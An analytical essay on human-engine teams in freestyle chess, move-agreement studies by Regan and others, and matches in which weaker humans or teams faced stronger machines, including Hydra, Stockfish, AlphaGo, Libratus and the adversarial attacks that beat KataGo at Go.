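Luck also played some part. One move can decide a knockout of four-game matches, and one win decided the final, but luck can't explain the earlier rounds. ZackS scored 12.5 out of 15 across the qualifier and main event. If half of all games were drawn and ZackS had been only as strong as its opponents, it would have had about one chance in 6,000 of doing so. This shows that ZackS was stronger than a typical entrant, but not that it was the strongest team in the knockout, because its opponents in the qualifier were presumably weaker than those it met later.

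Some people suspected that a strong grandmaster was secretly helping Cramton and Stephen. Kasparov was the main suspect, but he denied it and joked that the rules would have allowed help from the devil. Cramton and Stephen said that no one had helped them. They played from home, so the evidence for this is their word and a detailed account of how they worked.

Calling them weak is also misleading, because they were weak only at unaided chess, and few people could have had more practice at using engines. Their victory is good evidence that this skill can matter more than a chess rating. We can learn little from it about which parts of their process mattered, because they changed the number of people, the number of engines, the preparation and the way they chose moves all at once.

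### Engines playing alone catch up

Within two years, engines playing alone had become far more successful. The second tournament, in spring 2006, had a shorter time limit, and four of the finalists were engines playing alone. The organisers then lengthened the games to give the humans more chance to contribute.

Adding a human to an engine helped only for a while. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes the main event of the sixth tournament, which had 112 entrants from 30 countries. The winner, "Mission control", was the engine Rybka running on 32 processors with nobody choosing its moves. Five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engines playing alone, as were about half the entrants, so engines and centaurs (humans playing with engines) qualified at about the same rate. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, played Mission control in the fifth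 round and couldn't tell whether it was an engine or a centaur.

ZackS finished 54th with 4 points out of 8. This single result is weak evidence that the 2005 victory was a fluke. Anson Williams, an English player, finished 83rd in the same event and won the next championship later that year.

None of the six grandmasters qualified. This is only weak evidence for Kasparov's view that process matters more than chess strength, because with so few grandmasters, all of them would have missed out more than half the time if qualifiers had been drawn at random. Five of the six finished in the top 43, so chess strength may still have helped.

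In 2014, Nickel said that, judging by the tournaments of 2005 to 2008, the answer to whether centaurs were better than engines was "yes, but...". Centaurs did best in round-robin finals, because they knew their opponents in advance and could prepare. Their advantage was smaller in large events, where they learned their next opponent at short notice.

### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

The best comparison of centaurs and engines comes from the Freestyle Battle, an online tournament that ran from February to April 2014. Each of the 30 invited players played every other once, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round, players could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. Sixteen always played as centaurs, nine usually did, and only two always let an engine play alone. Williams and his helpers, playing as "Intagrand", won with 20.5 points from 29 games,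 a point ahead of the next player, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

A centaur was likely to win a tournament in which most players were centaurs, so the games between centaurs and engines are more informative. The centaurs led those games by 53.5 to 42.5 after 18 rounds, according to Nickel's count in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

| Centaurs' colour | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
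|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |

The centaurs scored 56 per cent overall, but they had White more often, which helps. Giving the two colours equal weight reduces the score to 54.4 per cent, equivalent to an advantage of about 31 Elo points. Over 96 games with this many draws, luck typically moves the score by about three percentage points, so the true advantage could easily have been 10 or 50 Elo points, and might have been zero.

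Nickel thought the advantage came mainly from the opening, since 20 of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White. The advantage also depended on the engine they faced. Cryptic, a private engine running on unusually powerful computers, won four games against them, lost four and drew 22. Against all the other engines, the centaurs scored 58 per cent.

Some of the centaurs' advantages came from using more than one engine. They could compare programs that disagreed, look longer at critical positions and aim for positions that their opponent's engine was known to misjudge. But they lost time operating their machines, and sometimes made mistakes that an engine alone would have avoided. An engine playing alone could use all of its opponent's thinking time to analyse the reply it expected, and answer at once if the guess was right.

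Using several engines didn't always prevent a centaur from making mistakes. In one game between centaurs, Erdogan Günes passed over a winning queen check because his engines evaluated it as no better than a draw. While Günes was still thinking, his opponent, William Fuller, had seen on his own screen how strong the check was. Fuller's prediction would count as wrong if match rate were the only test, even though he had foreseen a better move than the one Günes played.

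These games don't directly test whether a human improves on an engine, because the two sides had different engines, hardware and opening preparation. In a fairer test, the same player, with the same computer and prepared openings, would play some games as a centaur and let the engine play alone in others. Nine of the players did switch between the two, but they let the engine play alone mostly when they were busy, and Nickel doesn't report their results separately.

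No later tournament of this size seems to have compared centaurs with engines playing alone, so there is no direct measure of what a human adds to today's much stronger engines. Draws would make it hard to measure. Two thirds of the games in the Freestyle Battle were drawn, as were almost all games in recent correspondence finals. If 95 games in 100 are drawn, even a centaur that wins the other five scores only 52.5 per cent, which corresponds to an advantage of 17 Elo points over the engine.

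Draws also narrow the gap in results between a stronger and a weaker player. If both have engines that rarely lose, a club player can draw with a grandmaster by following the engine's advice.

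## Whether aided teams chose the moves of a stronger engine

Few freestyle players wrote down the moves they expected, so nobody can score their predictions directly. But a team that chooses the move a stronger player would make in the same position has in effect predicted that player. A researcher can therefore take old games, have a newer engine choose a move in every position, and count how often the team chose the same one.

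Regan did this for the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008. His study, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, covers 4,374 performances, each consisting of one side's moves in an event or in part of a long match. The freestyle tournaments supplied 850 of them. Most of the others came from engines playing alone. The judge was Stockfish 4, which came out in August 2013, five years after the last of these tournaments. It searched each position to a depth of 19, or roughly 19 turns ahead, and Regan used its evaluations to calculate three things:

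1. The match rate, or how often the side played Stockfish's first choice.
2. The raw error, or how much worse than Stockfish's choice the side's moves were on average, measured in pawns.
3. The scaled error, which counts a mistake for less when one side is already ahead, because players make larger errors in such positions.

### More agreement, but no less error

Regan compared the 850 freestyle performances with 849 by computers from the same years. If the two groups had been equally good, each should have taken about half of the top places. On match rate, the freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On both measures of error, they took slightly less than half of the top places.

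Regan traces the error result to one group of computer games. CEGT, a website that tests engines, supplied 424 of the computer performances, and these had much lower errors than those from computer tournaments. The CEGT engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while freestyle teams had between 60 and 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds a move. Extra thinking time may explain part of the engines' success.

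Counting top places also favours whichever side plays shorter games, because luck affects a small sample more. In the games that Regan later studied in more detail, a freestyle team made about 37 analysed moves per game and an engine about 56. Over ten games, luck would typically move the team's match rate by about 2.5 percentage points and the engine's by 2.1. This would put extra freestyle performances at both the top and the bottom of the list, even if the teams were no better on average. The same effect should have helped the teams in the ranking by error, where they still took fewer than half of the top places, so that result is a little worse for them than it looks.

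One side can match Stockfish's moves more often than another and still lose as much through its errors. Suppose a team matches Stockfish on 65 moves out of 100 and loses an average of 0.2 pawns on each of the other 35, for a total of 7 pawns. An engine that matches on only 60 moves but loses an average of 0.175 pawns on each of the other 40 also loses 7.

This could easily happen if the team and the engine face different kinds of position. When one move is much better than the rest, missing it does serious harm, but a good player will usually find it, so agreeing with an engine on it is weak evidence of anything. When five moves are almost equally good, even an excellent player will often choose a different one from Stockfish, which does almost no harm. On his web page *Measuring Fidelity to a Computer Agent*, Regan argues that the chess world has misunderstood this point when judging accusations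 of cheating.

Regan (2014) reports in *Computer and Human Preference Divergences at Chess* that Paul Morphy matched an engine's first choice on 67.8 per cent of 121 moves in some casual games in Paris in 1858. That is about the same rate as the grandmaster Alexei Shirov's at a top tournament in 2009. But Regan calculated that a player rated only 2350 would have matched on almost 60 per cent of Morphy's positions. In a fuller analysis, Morphy's rate was lower and no longer remarkable.

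### The positions that aided teams reach

Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, measured how much the positions affected the match rate. They took 129 games from the finals of three freestyle tournaments and 84 games between seven leading engines of the same period. The engine Rybka 3 evaluated every reasonable move in each position. Regan's formula for turning evaluations into probabilities then gave the match rate expected of a player of any chosen strength. Because the player's strength is the same for both sets of games, any difference in the expected match rate must come from the positions.

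| Expected match rate | Engine games | Freestyle games |
|---|---|---|
| Player rated 2500, all turns | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Player rated 3050, all turns | 59.5% | 65.0% |
| Player rated 2500, first 60 turns | 51.7% | 54.9% |
| Player rated 3050, first 60 turns | 62.2% | 65.7% |

The same 3050-rated player would match 5.5 percentage points more often in the freestyle games. In either set of games, going from 2500 to 3050 raises the match rate by about ten points, so the change of positions has the same effect as roughly 300 rating points. Part of the difference is because engines play much longer games. If turns after the 60th are removed, the effect falls to 3.5 percentage points, or about 180 rating points, which is still large.

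So aided teams steered towards forcing positions, in which one move stands out. Regan and colleagues see this as a human preference for settling matters early, whereas engines playing alone tend to keep their options open. The teams' engines would have let them do the same, and Regan concludes that "the humans called the shots". The preference need not be a weakness. Teams might choose forcing lines because they can check them thoroughly, which would fit the earlier argument that analysis settles tactical questions better than quiet ones. They might also have prepared sharp openings to win.

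A low average error is also harder to achieve in forcing positions. ChessBase's *The quality of play at the Candidates* notes that players who prefer simple positions look more accurate. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* similarly notes that attacking players may accept larger errors to give their opponents difficult problems. So the teams' average error may make their play look worse than it was.

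Regan's formula corrects for the difficulty of the positions when it estimates strength. By this formula, the freestyle finalists performed at 3106 and the engines at 2985. Leaving out the turns after the 60th cuts the teams' lead from 121 points to 56, because the engines did worse in long endings. Even the smaller lead is probably more than luck. The teams' 3106 was also about level with the 3083 of leading engines playing alone in 2013. These ratings support the claim that humans and machines together played stronger chess than the machines of their day better than the match rates do.

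The advantage may not have lasted. At the Freestyle Battle of 2014, the aided teams again reached more forcing positions, but Regan and colleagues' preliminary analysis did not find that they played clearly better than engines alone. The aided teams still won slightly more than they lost against the engines, which fits Nickel's view that their advantage came mainly from the opening.

### Was the judge really stronger?

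The test depends on the engine used to judge the moves being stronger than the teams, and in Regan's study Stockfish 4 probably wasn't. Regan ran it on a single processor thread of an ordinary PC, and it rarely took more than 20 seconds a move. With as much time as the teams had, it would have been a very strong opponent. He and his colleagues estimate that a slightly later version of Stockfish, searching to the same depth, played at a rating of about 2700, some 400 points below their estimate for the freestyle finalists.

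A weaker judge can still be useful for comparing groups. Regan compares it to a net whose holes are larger than most of the particles in the water, but which still catches more particles where the water contains more. Guid, Perez and Bratko faced the same problem when they used the program Crafty to analyse the games of world champions, many of whom were rated above it. According to ChessBase's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, they argued that an engine gets stronger as it searches more deeply, so if the ranking of players stays the same at every depth, a stronger engine would probably produce that ranking too. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* objects that their ranking of the champions did change with depth.

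Even if the net works, a ranking can be right on average while the judge misses the best move in many positions. When a team sees further than the judge and plays a better move, the test counts that move as a disagreement. So the 85 places out of 100 show that the teams often played the move a later engine preferred after a quick search, but not how often they would have named the move that engine would choose after searching for an hour.

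The teams' own engines may also have resembled the engine used to judge their moves. Regan's earlier version of the study used Rybka 3, and many teams had used earlier versions of Rybka in their games, so agreement might have shown only that different versions of Rybka choose similar moves. He repeated the work with Stockfish 4 because only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed from 2005 to 2008. This makes direct copying an unlikely explanation, but all strong engines are alike in some ways, and a team that consults several can look for moves on which they agree. A fourth engine is more likely to choose a move that three others have chosen. In that case, the high match rate would show that teams were good at finding the consensus among engines, which is often a sound way to choose a move but is weaker evidence that they could foresee a stronger player's surprising moves.

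When Regan added engines from the five years after the last of these tournaments, some much stronger than any the teams had used, the freestyle teams still dominated the match-rate ranking. If match rate mainly measured strength, the newer engines should have pushed the teams down the list. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) also warns against relying on engine agreement alone, partly because it depends so much on context.

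### Your own move and your opponent's

A team can also more easily choose the move a stronger player would make when it has helped to create the position. It has picked the opening and steered the game towards problems it can analyse, and it may have studied the position several moves before it arose. An opponent will try to steer the game away from such positions. To measure foresight properly, Regan would have needed to know which moves the teams expected from their opponents, and game records don't contain that information.

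Opponents also have preferences that an engine's final evaluation doesn't capture. An engine searches to depth 1, then depth 2 and so on, and its evaluation of a move can rise or fall as deeper searches reveal a hidden strength or a trap. Regan found that these changes strongly affect which moves people choose. When players chose one of two moves with exactly equal values at the greatest depth, they chose the one the engine listed first 58 per cent of the time. The move listed first was usually the one that had looked better in shallower searches. Computers hardly show this preference.

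Regan advises using the deepest evaluation to judge how good a move is, but evaluations at every depth to predict whether someone will play it. A team preparing for a human grandmaster should therefore consider tempting moves as well as the best ones. Against another engine, the deepest evaluation should be a better guide.

### Does chess skill help a player use an engine?

If a team's good moves come from its engines, the chess strength of its human members may hardly matter. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) tested this by following the same people through ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. In engine tournaments, these people selected and adjusted an engine that then played alone.

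The researchers collected results from every official centaur and engine tournament held up to 2017 and identified 112 participants who were members of FIDE. They added these players' ordinary games since 2000. In the main analysis, they used 4,929 ordinary games, 905 centaur games and 122 engine games to estimate how a player's rating affected the chances of winning, drawing and losing. They allowed for the opponent's rating, the colour of the pieces, the time limit and several other factors.

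In ordinary chess, 183 extra rating points raised the chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In centaur games, the same rating advantage had no detectable effect on winning and lowered the chance of losing by only about two percentage points. The engine games showed no clear effect, though 122 games are too few to rule one out.

The strength of the engine didn't predict success either. This may be because almost anybody could get a very strong engine free or for about $60, so players' engines differed too little to affect their results. A player with a bad engine might still have done worse.

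A player's previous record with machines did predict results. An increase of one standard deviation in this record raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points. Using past success to explain later success is circular, so Krakowski and colleagues also counted how many different engines each player had used. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. Neither measure isolates skill, because the researchers had no control for hardware, and a player with a faster computer would tend to keep doing well.

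Krakowski and colleagues go further and argue that skill with machines is unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their statistical model compared each player with the same player at other times, so it tested whether people got better with engines as their ordinary ratings rose. Most adults' ratings change slowly, and this comparison can't show whether a grandmaster would use an engine better than a club player.

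Strong players might also have stayed away from centaur chess. In 2005, the year of the first centaur tournaments in the study, the average rating was 2462 in centaur chess and 2487 in ordinary chess, but by 2014 the centaur average had fallen to 1928. The researchers found the same results when they used only the games from 2005 to 2008, before most strong players had left. They found the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten of these had studied computing or a related subject, and only six had an official chess rating, with an average of 1994. Success therefore probably didn't require great chess skill, although the other eight winners might have been different.

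The study also gives some idea of what the engines contributed, using Stockfish 10, which none of the players had, to judge the moves. Especially bad moves were about a sixth as common in centaur games as in ordinary ones, and especially good moves were about two fifths as common. Fewer mistakes give a stronger player fewer chances to win, and the share of draws was 39 per cent in ordinary games, 54 per cent in centaur games and 77 per cent in engine games.

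### Where a team's foresight comes from

These results suggest that most of an aided team's foresight comes from its engines, and people add to it mainly by deciding what the engines should examine and when to distrust them. Ciancarini and Pareschi interpret the results of Krakowski and colleagues similarly. Nobody has described this human work very precisely. Krakowski and colleagues looked for an explanation of how people add value in engine tournaments but found none, perhaps because competitors keep their settings secret.

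Lipton and Regan (2015), in *Playing Chess With the Devil*, show how somebody who knows almost nothing about chess could improve on an engine. They had met a three-time freestyle winner who had no chess rating at all. In their puzzle, Alice has a program that plays perfectly except in one position, and she doesn't know which. She proceeds like this:

1. For each legal move, she makes the move and lets the program play both sides to the end of the game.
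2. If the program's recommended move leads to a win, she plays it.
3. If the recommended move leads to a loss but another move leads to a win, she plays the other move.
4. If every move leads to a loss, she plays the recommended move.

This procedure never turns a winning position into a losing one. If the program's one mistake is in the position on the board, it plays all the games that follow correctly, and they will reveal the mistake. For the check to mislead Alice, the program would have to make mistakes in two different positions. The extra accuracy takes time, because with 30 legal moves and 80 turns left in the game, she needs about 2,400 moves from the program instead of one.

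Real engines make mistakes in many positions, and Lipton and Regan didn't fully solve the puzzle even for a program that makes mistakes in only two. But freestyle players did something similar when they followed an engine's suggestion further to see where it led, or checked it with a second engine. The extra foresight here comes from time and cross-checking, so the human doesn't have to understand the position better than the engine.

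Choosing a stronger engine's moves may not require a human. One reader of the puzzle objected that Alice and her program shouldn't be compared with the program alone, since combining several sources usually helps. A fairer comparison would be with an algorithm that had the same programs and chose between their moves by a fixed rule. Neither Regan's study nor the one by Krakowski and colleagues included such an algorithm, so they can't show whether the teams' human members did anything it could not have done.

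## Teams against a machine stronger than their tools

A team facing an opponent stronger than all its engines needs synergy, and may get it by learning something about the opponent that the engines can't provide. Only a few contests in chess, Go and poker have tested this, and most lasted only a few games.

### Nickel against Hydra

In September 2004, Arno Nickel began two correspondence games against Hydra, the machine that later did badly in the first freestyle tournament. Each side had 20 days per game plus two days per move, and Nickel could use ordinary engines and databases. Hydra's operators resigned one game in March 2005, and Hydra ran out of time in the other in May, when its position was already lost. The chessgames.com biography *Arno Nickel* gives the final score as 2.5–0.5, so a third game must have been a draw.

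Hydra was stronger than Nickel's engines, but perhaps not by much. ChessBase's *Hydra unbeatable in Abu Dhabi* (2004) reports that a 16-processor version, like the one Nickel faced, beat the leading engine Shredder 5.5–2.5 in August 2004. That score corresponds to a lead of about 140 Elo points, though luck can greatly affect the result of an eight-game match.

Nickel's notes contain several guesses about what Hydra would do. In *Nickel - Hydra*, about his game as White, he writes that after most of his possible 17th moves he expected Hydra to free its position by pushing a pawn to d6 or f6. He chose 17.Nd2 to provoke 17...d5, which would keep the centre closed while he attacked the king, and Hydra played that move. This is easier than predicting an opponent's move in a given position, because Nickel could look for a move whose reply he could guess.

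Nickel annotated the other game in *Hydra - Hydra*. Hydra's team had seen his usual defence in a practice game, so he chose a different one. At move 10 he correctly supposed that Hydra would avoid exchanging queens, since most programs were weak in endgames. Members of a computer-chess forum had suggested an aggressive knight move for White at move 14, and Nickel had a reply in mind, but Hydra played something else. He calls his comments "semi-live", so he may have written some of them after seeing Hydra's moves.

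Nickel nearly drew that game instead of winning it. At move 39 the position was level and Hydra offered a draw, but Nickel refused because he thought spectators would want to see the ending played out. Three moves later, only one move would have held the draw, and Hydra moved its king to the wrong square.

Hydra also had days to calculate, but Nickel believed it gained little from them. In a 2005 ChessBase interview, *GM Arno Nickel*, he said that once Hydra had the wrong idea in a quiet position, calculating more deeply didn't correct it, and that at most of the critical moments it played no better than he would have expected at tournament speed. Nickel was explaining his own win, but his account agrees with the evidence that engines gain less from each extra doubling of time.

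Nickel overestimated how much his discovery would help another player. In the same interview, he predicted that Michael Adams might draw his match against the newer Hydra 3–3, because Adams was a gifted positional player. Adams, who had no engine and only a few hours per game, lost heavily.

Nickel did much worse in another match, which he describes in *Das Fernschach lebt* ("Correspondence chess is alive"). He played six ordinary engines at once, each run by an anonymous operator. He had aimed to win 4.5–1.5, but with one game unfinished he was losing 1.5–3.5. He blamed himself for taking risks to avoid draws, and he was also playing about 25 other correspondence games. His opponents were partly human, since the operators could contribute their own chess knowledge. They could also give a single game all their attention and let their engines think for unusually long.

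Nickel had expected the engines to struggle with the strategic problems he set them, but they mostly handled them. He also found people easier to predict than computers in some positions, once he had played through enough of their games to understand their style. Although a program follows fixed instructions, an opponent who can't run it can't use those instructions to predict its moves.

Neither result is strong evidence about Nickel's strength. If he had been exactly as strong as his opponents, and half of all games were drawn, he would have done at least this well against Hydra about 11 per cent of the time and at least this badly against the planets, over five games, about 17 per cent of the time.

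### Two grandmasters with an old engine

In 2014, Tyson Mao and Jesse Levinson organised two matches in California to test whether a grandmaster with a weaker engine could match a stronger engine. Daniel Naroditsky played Stockfish in July, and Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked fifth in the world, played it in August. Both had help from Rybka 3, an engine from 2008.

Rybka was 200 to 240 rating points weaker than Stockfish. According to a forum post by Nitro, one of the organisers (*Nakamura vs Stockfish, public match 8/23*), Rybka also ran on a 2008 MacBook while Stockfish ran on a new eight-core Mac Pro, which probably made the real gap larger. Stockfish had no opening library or tablebases. Each side had 45 minutes per game plus 30 seconds a move.

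Naroditsky lost three games and drew one. His article about the match, *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, is unusually useful because he mentions which of Stockfish's moves he and Rybka had predicted. In the first game, he writes, he was practically sure that Stockfish would go after a pawn with its knight at move 13. It made a quiet rook move instead, and he still couldn't say exactly why the move was so strong. Two moves later he followed Rybka's top suggestion and lost a pawn, because Rybka had badly underestimated Stockfish's reply. Stockfish then advanced its pawns against his king. Naroditsky had expected this attack, which Rybka had not predicted, but by then he had no good defence.

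He found it hard to judge when to trust Rybka. In the second game he had a locked position that Rybka rated as equal. Tired after a long defence, he quickly played a pawn move that Rybka briefly ranked first, and it lost. He wrote that he would never have made the move if he had thought about it himself. In the third game he made the opposite mistake, rejecting Rybka's correct advice at move 15 because he was reluctant to open a file.

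The fourth game went better because he foresaw a type of mistake. He believed engines misjudged positions in which the pawns block each other, so he chose the King's Indian Defence, which often leads to them, despite Rybka's unfavourable evaluations. Stockfish let him block the position at move 12. It kept evaluating its own side as better and moved its pieces back and forth until the game was drawn under the fifty-move rule, after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

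Nakamura also got a blocked position from the King's Indian in one of the two games he played with Rybka's help. Klein reports in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* that Nakamura then opened it himself by pushing a pawn on move 115. Rybka's analysis had indicated that Stockfish would bring its rook to e3 and push its g-pawn, with an advantage of almost a pawn. Nakamura's pawn move weakened the squares around his king, and he resigned on move 147.

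He had acted on a weaker engine's forecast of Stockfish's plan. Nobody can check the forecast, because he changed the position before Stockfish could carry out the plan. But he may have given up a draw by acting on it instead of waiting.

Nakamura drew the other game he played with Rybka's help. He then played two games without Rybka in which Stockfish started a pawn down, and again drew one and lost one.

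Together the two grandmasters scored 1 point in six games with Rybka's help. Based on the published ratings, the Elo formula predicts 1.3 points for Rybka alone in those games, so there is no sign that the grandmasters improved on it. If they had added 100 rating points, the expected total would have been about 2 points. Luck typically moves such a total by 0.7, so six games are too few to rule out a gain of that size.

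### Five Go champions against AlphaGo

Rybka was at least a strong engine, whereas the five Go professionals who played AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China, on 26 May 2017 had only one another to consult. An earlier version of AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, the year before. The five professionals, Zhou Ruiyang, Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue and Tang Weixing, were all world champions.

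According to the American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017), the five players had their own board for trying out variations as they discussed them. They resigned to AlphaGo after 254 moves. The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* says they never got a real chance.

Andy Okun, who reported from the event, wrote that this version of AlphaGo had gone 60 games undefeated against top professionals. If its average opponent had had a 5 per cent chance of winning each game, AlphaGo would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a run. A player with a 5 per cent chance of winning is about 510 Elo points weaker, so the gap between AlphaGo and the professionals was probably larger than that. Most of those games were played online, though, and serious games might have been a little closer.

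DeepMind's David Silver said that in matches between versions of AlphaGo, the one at Wuzhen was three stones stronger than the one that beat Lee, meaning it could give the older version three extra stones at the start and still have an even game. He warned that this might not apply against human opponents. Professionals suggested one reason was that AlphaGo tended to play slack moves when it was ahead. This habit also makes close scores misleading. In the same week Ke Jie, the world's top player, lost to it by half a point, the smallest possible margin.

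With a gap this large, we can learn almost nothing from a single loss about the value of consulting. Even if consulting had made the five players 300 points stronger than any of them alone, the team would still have lost more than three games in four.

The players' comments give little evidence of what they foresaw. In the press report by DeepMind's owner, Google (2017), Shi said that the team had learned a lot, and Chen said that playing as a team was fun but took a lot of coordination. Neither named a move that the team had expected or missed. Shi was more specific about some games that AlphaGo had played against itself, which DeepMind showed to several professionals that week. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) quotes him as saying they were "Like nothing I've ever seen before" and were how he imagined games from far in the future. Shi, a world champion, would presumably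 have predicted few of the moves in games he found that strange.

Another game on the same day suggests that AlphaGo's moves weren't always so strange. Two professionals, Gu Li and Lian Xiao, played each other, each alternating moves with his own copy of AlphaGo. The American Go Association reports that the partners agreed with each other's moves, though they sometimes surprised each other. But it is easier to approve of a move after seeing it than to predict it.

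### Four poker professionals against Libratus

The team at Wuzhen had one game to learn how its opponent played. Four poker professionals had much longer in January 2017, when they played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which each player holds two hidden cards and can bet as much as they have.

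The professionals played separately but worked as a team away from the table. Noam Brown, one of the program's two creators, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* that they were "studying and strategizing together throughout the event".

Anticipating an opponent is different in poker because a good player sometimes bluffs and sometimes doesn't with the same cards, so that opponents can't infer the cards from the bets. Even if the team knew Libratus's strategy perfectly, they could often predict only the odds of each action. They could hope to learn how often Libratus bluffed in some situation, or to find a kind of bet that it handled badly.

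Bet sizes were a natural place to look for a weakness. There are too many possible bets for a program to prepare for each, so it plans for a limited number of sizes. A program that has planned for a bet of $100 may treat a bet of $101 as $100. A one-dollar difference does no harm, but a bet halfway between two planned sizes might get a poor response.

Libratus repaired such weaknesses during the match. eTeknix's *AI Wipes the Floor with Four Poker Pros* quotes the university's explanation that, after each day's play, an algorithm analysed the holes the professionals had exploited. The program then worked out a better strategy overnight to fix those holes. The professionals had suspected the researchers of changing the program by hand, which the researchers denied.

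Jimmy Chou, one of the four, said in Spice and Allen (2017), *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*, that "the bot gets better and better every day." He also said that he and his colleagues had underestimated it at first, so part of the improvement he saw may have been a change in their opinion of the bot.

The scores only weakly support Chou's impression. After nine days and 49,240 hands, Libratus led by $459,154 in chips, or about $9 a hand. It finished with about $1.76 million, so it won roughly $18 a hand over the rest. But poker winnings vary so much that luck alone would typically produce a difference of about this size. Libratus did beat all four players, though, and its total lead was far too large to be luck.

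The professionals may have studied well and still gained little lasting benefit, because each time they exploited a weakness, they gave Libratus the information it needed to fix it. Kasparov had a similar advantage over the World Team in 1999, but he could see the team's ideas before it played them, because he could read its forum.

### How weaker players beat KataGo

The most successful attack on a stronger machine came from researchers who could study an unchanging copy of it. KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how the researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well in the ordinary sense.

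A Go program normally plans ahead by assuming that its opponent will choose good moves. The attacker did something different:

1. It considered a move of its own.
2. It gave the resulting position to a copy of KataGo's neural network and found out which replies the network favoured.
3. It continued from those replies, again using the copy for KataGo's moves and its own network for the rest.
4. After many games, training strengthened the choices that had led to wins.

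The attacker didn't need to be as strong as KataGo to predict its moves, because it could look them up. The researchers couldn't read or alter the numbers inside KataGo's network, but they could query it on as many positions as they liked. Arbital's version of Vinge's Principle leaves out this kind of machine aid. Shoresh and Loewenstein's oracle had the same advantage in chess.

The attacker found a mistake that KataGo made repeatedly. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The attacker let KataGo surround some of its stones with a large ring, then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo didn't defend the ring until it was too late, and losing so many stones at once lost it the game. People handle these shapes easily, but the attacker could still beat KataGo when it examined up to ten million positions per move.

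One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to do the same thing without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs, not only KataGo. The skill could pass from a program to a person because it consisted of a recognisable pattern and a way to bring it about, although Yudkowsky had pointed out that people can't copy a skill from one head to another. The human attacker didn't have to predict KataGo's next move very often either, as long as he knew that it would misjudge the ring.

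### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers began adding positions from these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence and two others. One was to repeatedly train a new attacker against the program and then repair the program. The other was to use a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but new attackers trained against the repaired programs beat all three.

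| KataGo version | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

In February 2024, between these two versions, the developer had added positions from the attack that won 65 per cent of the time. The researchers then retrained an older attacker against the May version. The attacker learned to build a larger, more oblong shape than before, and KataGo again failed to recognise that the shape was in danger.

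The repairs helped. Both win rates are well below the original 97 per cent, and the researchers suggest that the training made attacks harder and may have narrowed their range. The two figures in the table don't establish a trend, because KataGo also had 16 times as much search in the second test. The latest version tested was from May 2024, so the tests don't show whether later repairs have succeeded.

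### Gap, time, tools and access

| Weaker side | Machine's lead | Time to think | Access to the machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | About 140 Elo points over an ordinary engine | Days per move | A practice game | Won 2.5–0.5 |
| Naroditsky and Nakamura, with Rybka | 200 to 240 points over Rybka | 45 minutes per game, plus 30 seconds a move | Anyone could download Stockfish | Lost 1–5 |
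| Five Go champions | Probably over 500 points over each of them | One game in a day | Earlier published games | Lost the only game |
| Four poker professionals | Not known beforehand | 20 days of play | Their own hands against it, while it adapted | Lost heavily |
| KataGo's attackers | Far above any human | Long training beforehand | As many questions to a copy as they liked | Won 97%, later 65% and 56% |

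Access to a copy of the machine explains these results much better than the size of the gap in strength. The gap can't explain them on its own, because the researchers beat a machine far stronger than any of them. When KataGo changed, known attacks sometimes stopped working, and the researchers succeeded again after training their attacker against the new version. If the attacker had simply become better at Go, it wouldn't have needed this retraining.

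Having a copy of the stronger program isn't enough, though. Stockfish was free in 2014, so both grandmasters could have practised against it for weeks, and Nakamura could also study Naroditsky's draw. A team also needs time to study the copy, and the program must have a weakness that somebody can find and bring about repeatedly. Stockfish's weakness in blocked positions mostly offered opponents a draw, whereas KataGo lost whole games because it misjudged rings.

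Nickel may have done better than Naroditsky and Nakamura because he had more time. With two days for each move, he could check his engines' suggestions, whereas Naroditsky blamed two of his worst moves on haste. But Nickel's opponent was also closer in strength to his tools, and engines in 2004 had more weaknesses for a human to find. Because the matches differed in all these ways, they can't show how much time alone mattered. A reader of Naroditsky's article proposed letting several elite grandmasters play the top engine with about a week for each move, which would at least show how much long thinking helps against a modern machine. If today's correspondence games are any guide, though, nearly every game would be drawn.

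The effect of a team's tools is even harder to judge from these contests. The five Go champions played without an engine and lost, but nobody repeated the game with the same team using an older version of AlphaGo. In the poker match, the four professionals studied Libratus over the same 20 days that overnight repairs were changing it. If the researchers had switched off the repairs for half of those days, they could have used the scores to tell whether the players were learning to anticipate Libratus faster than it was changing.
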